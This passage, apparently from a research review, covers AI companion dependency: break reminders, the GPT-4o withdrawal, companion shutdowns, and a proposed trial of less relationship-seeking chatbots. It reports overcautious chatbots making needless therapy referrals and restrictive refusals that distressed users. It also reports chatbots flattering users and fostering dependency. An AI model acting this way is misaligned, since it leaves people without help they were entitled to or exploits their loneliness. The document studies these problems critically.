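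The closest study, *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flags problems in replies, including flattery and claims to have human feelings. The tool hid its flags for a week and then showed them for a week. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said it had made them more aware of potential harms. But participants did not report checking information, consulting other sources or seeking other viewpoints more often while they could see the flags. If anything, they reported doing these things less.

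One participant said that noticing the flattery made them put less emotion into their messages. Others were reassured when no flag appeared, and one felt more comfortable trusting unflagged replies. A three-hour reminder could have a similar side effect if users take its absence as a sign that their use is normal. The study had no randomized control group and did not test break reminders, but it suggests that a company should not count awareness as success.

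Companies could test break reminders at fairly low cost where the law lets them vary the reminder. They could show some adult users no reminder, others the current one, and others one with a clear exit, then record who leaves and who returns within an hour. To see whether anyone became less dependent, they would need to give users a questionnaire a few months later.

### Could the reminder hurt lonely users?

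Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo think that reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot could do harm, and UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their case. People in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it cannot judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. A person who feels supported by nothing else may feel lonelier when told that the support is artificial. In the worst case, the researchers warn, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the companion, a wish that one young person expressed in a last message before dying.

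Their paper is an opinion piece and includes no trial showing that reminders have these effects. Its premise that users already know they are talking to an AI is well supported, though. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi found guilt and grief among teenagers who knew that their companions were artificial. Knowing also seems to make an AI's messages less comforting. In a 2024 study, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written messages made people feel heard, but less so when people learned that an AI had written them.

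Bores could reply that this loss of comfort is intended, since a slightly less comforting companion gives users more reason to call a friend. That may be right for users who have a friend to call, but the housebound woman would lose some comfort and gain nothing. A trial would have to include isolated users to show which effect is more common.

The objection applies much less to a time reminder such as "You have been here for two hours", which contains no judgement about whether the companion is real. California's law combines the two messages, so a company cannot give minors only the time reminder, which is the useful part. An early New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, went further and would have required companions to state in large capital letters that they were "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law lets companies choose the wording, so they can phrase the message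 kindly.

### Habituation

People stop noticing messages that they see often, especially when the wording never changes. Of the 71 players who stopped playing at the plain slot-machine pop-up, 59 ignored it at least once in another session. Of the 139 who stopped at the improved message, 98 did the same. A message that works in one session may therefore fail in another. These figures don't prove habituation, because Auer and Griffiths did not report whether players stopped before or after the sessions in which they ignored the message.

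New York requires a daily notice at the start of use, so someone who uses a companion every day will get about 365 identical messages a year. Users will probably dismiss most of them unread, which would reduce both the benefit Bores hopes for and the harm Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear.

Frequent warnings can also make important ones easier to miss. The tool that Elangovan and colleagues tested flagged 44% of replies in the second week, and more than 90% of those flags were for minor problems. Still, when participants rated flags, they found about two-thirds helpful, perhaps because each one referred to something specific in the conversation.

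### Which moments and wordings to try

What follows is inference from gambling, phones and small studies, since nobody has tested these choices on dependent chatbot users.

A reminder should wait for a natural pause. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompts desk workers to take breaks. Eight of the 20 participants complained about prompts that came while they were concentrating. One participant ignored two prompts while working on a hard problem, then got up at the third because they had just solved it. In a roleplay, the equivalent pause would be the end of a scene.

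Some conversations may justify an earlier reminder. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, though this is only a correlation among people who reported harm. A pop-up in the middle of a declaration of love would seem cruel, but a company could wait until that moment has passed and still show the next reminder earlier than scheduled.

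For users who say they want to cut down, the pause should come before the first message, as it does with the app one sec. It could show how many times they have visited that day, which would help the student more than any measure of session length.

The message should compare the person's own figures with their plan, for example: "You've been here 95 minutes. You planned 45." One button should close the conversation and save the user's place, and the other should let the user continue. The slot-machine message also told players that few people play as long as they do. On a chatbot, that comparison could shame someone who is ill at home and has a good reason for long conversations.

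The app, rather than the companion, should deliver the message. FocusBuddy's pet became visibly sad when users skipped a prompt, and one user said this made a ten-minute delay feel like a penalty. A companion that looked hurt when its user took a break would be worse, because it would punish the user for leaving.

The app should tell users that the chatbot is not human at the start of a session or whenever they seem confused about it. If a user is describing grief or thoughts of suicide, the app should delay any scheduled break reminder and help the user reach a person. Where the law requires a notice at that moment, the company could put the offer of human help before the statement about AI.

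## Whether reducing dependency makes chatbots less helpful

A change that makes users less dependent on a chatbot may not be worth making if it also makes the chatbot less useful to them. Kirk and colleagues found that colder versions of a chatbot got about the same helpfulness ratings as warmer ones, but a single rating can obscure differences between situations. A user may find a colder chatbot just as good at planning a week of meals and still miss the warmer one when he cannot sleep.

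### Four meanings of helpfulness

A chatbot can be helpful in at least four senses:

- Approval: the user likes a reply just after reading it.
- Task success: the chatbot does what the user asked, and does it correctly.
- Relief: the user feels less lonely or upset by the end of the conversation.
- Endorsed benefit: months later, knowing how things turned out, the user thinks the chatbot did them good.

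Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city writes at midnight that he wants company. A relationship-seeking chatbot says it was hoping he would write, and they talk until two. A version designed to discourage dependency listens for twenty minutes, helps him write a message to his brother for the morning, and suggests that he try to sleep. These are plausible results, not measured ones:

| | Relationship-seeking version | Changed version |
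|---|---|---|
| Approval | High | Lower |
| Task success | He asked for company and got two hours of it | He got twenty minutes and a message he had not asked for |
| Relief | Strong until he closes the app | Moderate |
| Endorsed benefit | Low if he is tired every day and still knows nobody | High if his brother starts calling |

If he has no brother and nobody else to write to, the changed version may be worse in all four senses.

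User approval and task success can also diverge. When Meta trained its chatbot to get more heart reactions from users, its graded helpfulness fell, so training a chatbot less to please users might improve its performance on some tasks. Friction is more likely to interfere with tasks, as it did in Chen and Gero's writing experiment.

### Needless referrals

A cautious chatbot may recommend therapy to someone who has only had a bad day. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier research in which abrupt refusals and overly restrictive safety behaviour distressed users. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues was upset when her chatbot recommended a therapist she could not afford. OpenAI's compliance scores would probably not reflect the problem, since a referral can follow the policy and still be useless to the user.

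Even when a detector is good, most of the users it flags do not have the problem, so a chatbot that recommended therapy to all of them would mostly be making needless referrals.

### Coldness and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model as an option within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

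*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others complained that GPT-5 was less creative, so they felt it was worse for their tasks as well as less comforting.

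*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the hashtag over eight months. A language model classified them, and 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

Some users objected to safety measures while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. About 8% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about changes like this to the model's behavior.

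The posts are good evidence that the changes hurt some people, but they don't show how many. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

### Whether newer models became less empathetic

Many protesters said that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending identical messages to GPT-4o, to o4-mini (a model OpenAI built for reasoning) and to GPT-5-mini (a small model from the GPT-5 family). A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. Each model went through every conversation five times, for a total of 2,100 replies. An automated tool scored the replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including these three:

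| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to +0.33 points for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, so a large drop in what the tool measures is unlikely.

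The newer models were better at detecting danger. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o also missed more warning signs in a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the chatbot. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional, especially about panic attacks.

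The study has serious limitations. The scoring tool belongs to a company that the first author founded, and no human raters checked its scores. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, so the tool may not distinguish good replies from very good ones. The researchers also used the models without ChatGPT's memory of the user, and GPT-5-mini is not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o as the default.

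Even a perfect version of this test would measure what the models write, while the protesters were describing how the conversations felt. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o for a year could miss its jokes or its rhythm, neither of which is empathy. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so users remembered its best moments. The evidence for this is weak because o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and few people mourned it. Keeman and Keeman respond that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini.

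GPT-4o was the most reliable of the three models at referring medical questions to professionals. It was also the one users loved, so a chatbot can be cautious about advice without feeling cold.

### Companions that disappeared

A shutdown takes away every kind of help at once. Jaime Banks found that Soulmate's users described its closure in 2023 as a deletion, a departure or a death. According to Lai's summary, users who thought of their companion as a persona tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in that app grieved as if it had died. Many GPT-4o users similarly believed their companion couldn't exist without that model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Only 2% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives.

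The largest closures came in China in July 2026, when rules on AI companions took effect. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) says the rules ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two general assistants with hundreds of millions of users combined, removed users' custom characters. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), these included tutors and assistants as well as companions, although the rules exempt productivity tools. So some users lost help with tasks because of a rule about emotional dependence.

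Doubao gave users 12 days' notice. They could move their characters, but not the memories of past conversations, to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, according to Huxiu's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026). Anyone who wanted to keep a chat history had to save it by hand, and some histories ran to tens of thousands of messages.

The same policy can help one person and hurt another, as two users interviewed by Sixth Tone show. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, talked to a video game character for more than five hours a day and said the character had pulled her out of self-doubt. A woman surnamed Chen built a copy of her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. Her use became an addiction and made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy on a third platform, so the closure did not end her dependency, at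 least at first.

People with little other support have the most to lose. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that she turned to AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) also reports that some users uploaded their chat histories to other apps to try to revive a companion.

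Some of those apps may be less careful. TMTPost's *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？* reports that smaller companies competed for Doubao's displaced users. Huxiu reports that some Chinese companion apps had let children skip the mode for minors with one tap or charged users to unlock intimate scenes. But nobody seems to have published figures on where Doubao's users went, so this drawback is plausible but unproven.

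A company can also run out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward. For seven weeks, users did not know whether they would lose their companions. On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it had found a buyer and that the platform would continue.

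### Planning for the end of a companion

Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, argue that developers of mental health chatbots should plan for the end before anyone starts using them. They propose that a developer should:

- tell users at the outset that the service may end, and repeat this from time to time
- guarantee a minimum notice period, with countdown reminders
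- reduce the chatbot's role gradually while teaching users to cope without it
- end with a conversation that reviews the user's progress and treats sadness as normal
- let users export their conversations and a personal coping plan
- give more time and human help to users at high risk, and cheap alternatives to those who have few.

Many people use such chatbots because no clinician is available, so most of these steps have to work automatically. Kelly and colleagues still think some form of continued access is usually better than even the best-planned ending.

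Their paper is a viewpoint, not a trial, and it relies largely on research about psychotherapy. In one study, clients who had agreed with their counsellor to stop felt prepared, while those whose counsellor ended the sessions were disappointed and worried. The comparison with psychotherapy suits therapy chatbots, whose users presumably hope to manage alone one day. Someone with an AI companion may not want that, and could experience a gradual withdrawal as rejection.

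Advance notice alone may not be enough either. Posts under #keep4o peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026, even though users had about two weeks' warning, which they didn't get in August. But by February the protesters were organized and had less reason to expect the model back.

Kelly and colleagues also apply their argument to "zombie AI", their term for a chatbot that stays available but whose personality changes. A developer that makes a familiar companion less relationship-seeking would be making this kind of change. To avoid causing the distress it wants to prevent, the developer should announce the change, introduce it over several weeks and let users save old conversations.

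### The case for keeping companions

Many users who defend their companions argue for choice as well as comfort. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote in August 2025. An adult who finds that a companion calms her at night can reasonably object when a company or government treats that calm as a symptom. A therapist makes a related point in a TechRadar headline: "Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful."

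Restrictions also do not address the loneliness that leads people to AI companions. Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek social comfort. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that society does not recognize the grief users feel after shutdowns, and that users can recover only when society recognizes it.

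These users can best judge whether a companion brings them relief, and those who have had one for a year or more can also say something about lasting benefit. But they cannot observe how their lives would have gone without it. The woman who built a copy of her former boyfriend would be "very willing to pay" to have it back, although it had kept her from moving on. The lack of a comparison also weakens the case for taking Li's companion away, since nobody showed that it had harmed her. Until someone shows such harm, developers should offer adults changes that reduce dependency, but not force these changes on anyone who is content.

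### A trial of dependency and helpfulness

A trial could replace much of this guesswork. It would recruit adults who already use a chatbot for company or emotional support, including many who have trouble cutting down, and randomly assign them for six months to:

1. the current model
2. a less relationship-seeking version
3. the current model with a friction tool, such as a pause before the app opens
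4. the less relationship-seeking version with the friction tool.

The researchers would measure dependency with a questionnaire about the past two weeks that covers all chatbots, not just the one in the trial. To measure task success, graders would judge whether each reply did what the user asked, without knowing which version wrote it. Participants would also report their wellbeing and, at the end, rate from 0 to 100 how much good the chatbot had done them. With their permission, their phones would record the use of rival chatbots. If dependency on the tested chatbot fell while use of a rival rose by the same amount, the change would only have shifted dependency to the rival.

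To succeed, a new version of a chatbot must reduce dependency and pass a non-inferiority test on helpfulness, which checks that it is not less helpful than the current model by more than a preset margin. The main measure of helpfulness should be the benefit that users themselves endorse, with task success tested separately. User approval is a poor measure because developers may have trained the current model to win it.

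A non-inferiority test is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen because a trial is small. With a margin of 3 points on the 100-point scale, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference has to lie above −3. If the interval extends 2.1 points either side of the estimate, a version that scores 0.8 points below the current model passes, because its interval runs from −2.9 to 1.3, but one that scores 1.2 points below fails, because its interval reaches −3.3.

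The researchers would have to follow everyone, including people who quit the app. They should also separately analyse the participants who kept to their assigned version. If half the participants switched off the friction tool, the groups would look more alike, and the tool could pass the test because so many people had turned it off.

### How many people the trial needs

If the new version is truly as helpful as the current one, the number of people needed in each group is:

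n = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided 2.5% test and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a margin of 3:

n = 2 × 625 × 7.85 / 9 = about 1,090

Four groups need about 4,360 people who finish. If a quarter drop out, the trial has to start with about 5,800.

The required sample size depends most on the margin, and halving it to 1.5 points would quadruple the number of people needed. It also depends on the assumption that the versions are equally helpful. A version that is actually 1 point worse would need about 2,450 people per group to have the same chance of passing.

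With 1,090 people per group, the trial would also have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dependency of 0.12 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues saw a difference of that size in problematic use after two weeks without AI, but could not distinguish it from chance. A version has to pass both tests, and if the results are independent, an 80% chance of passing each gives a 64% chance of passing both. Raising each chance to 90% would take about 1,460 people per group, or 7,800 recruits in total after allowing for dropout.

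### Rare severe harm

A trial of this size could still miss serious harm to a few people. If 1% of users lost their main source of support and their wellbeing fell by 30 points, the group's average would fall by only 0.3 points, a tenth of the margin.

Counting severe cases directly requires far more people, because the precision of the comparison depends on the number of cases rather than the number of participants. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a suicidal crisis during the six months. A group of 1,090 would have about one. Even if the group had none, the true rate could be as high as one in 360. The researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk, and about 47,000 in each to detect a halving.

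Only a large company could run such a comparison on its own. It could keep the old version available to a random group of users after releasing the new one. It could then ask clinicians to review every crisis without knowing which version the person used. Makers of smaller companion apps would have to pool their cases.
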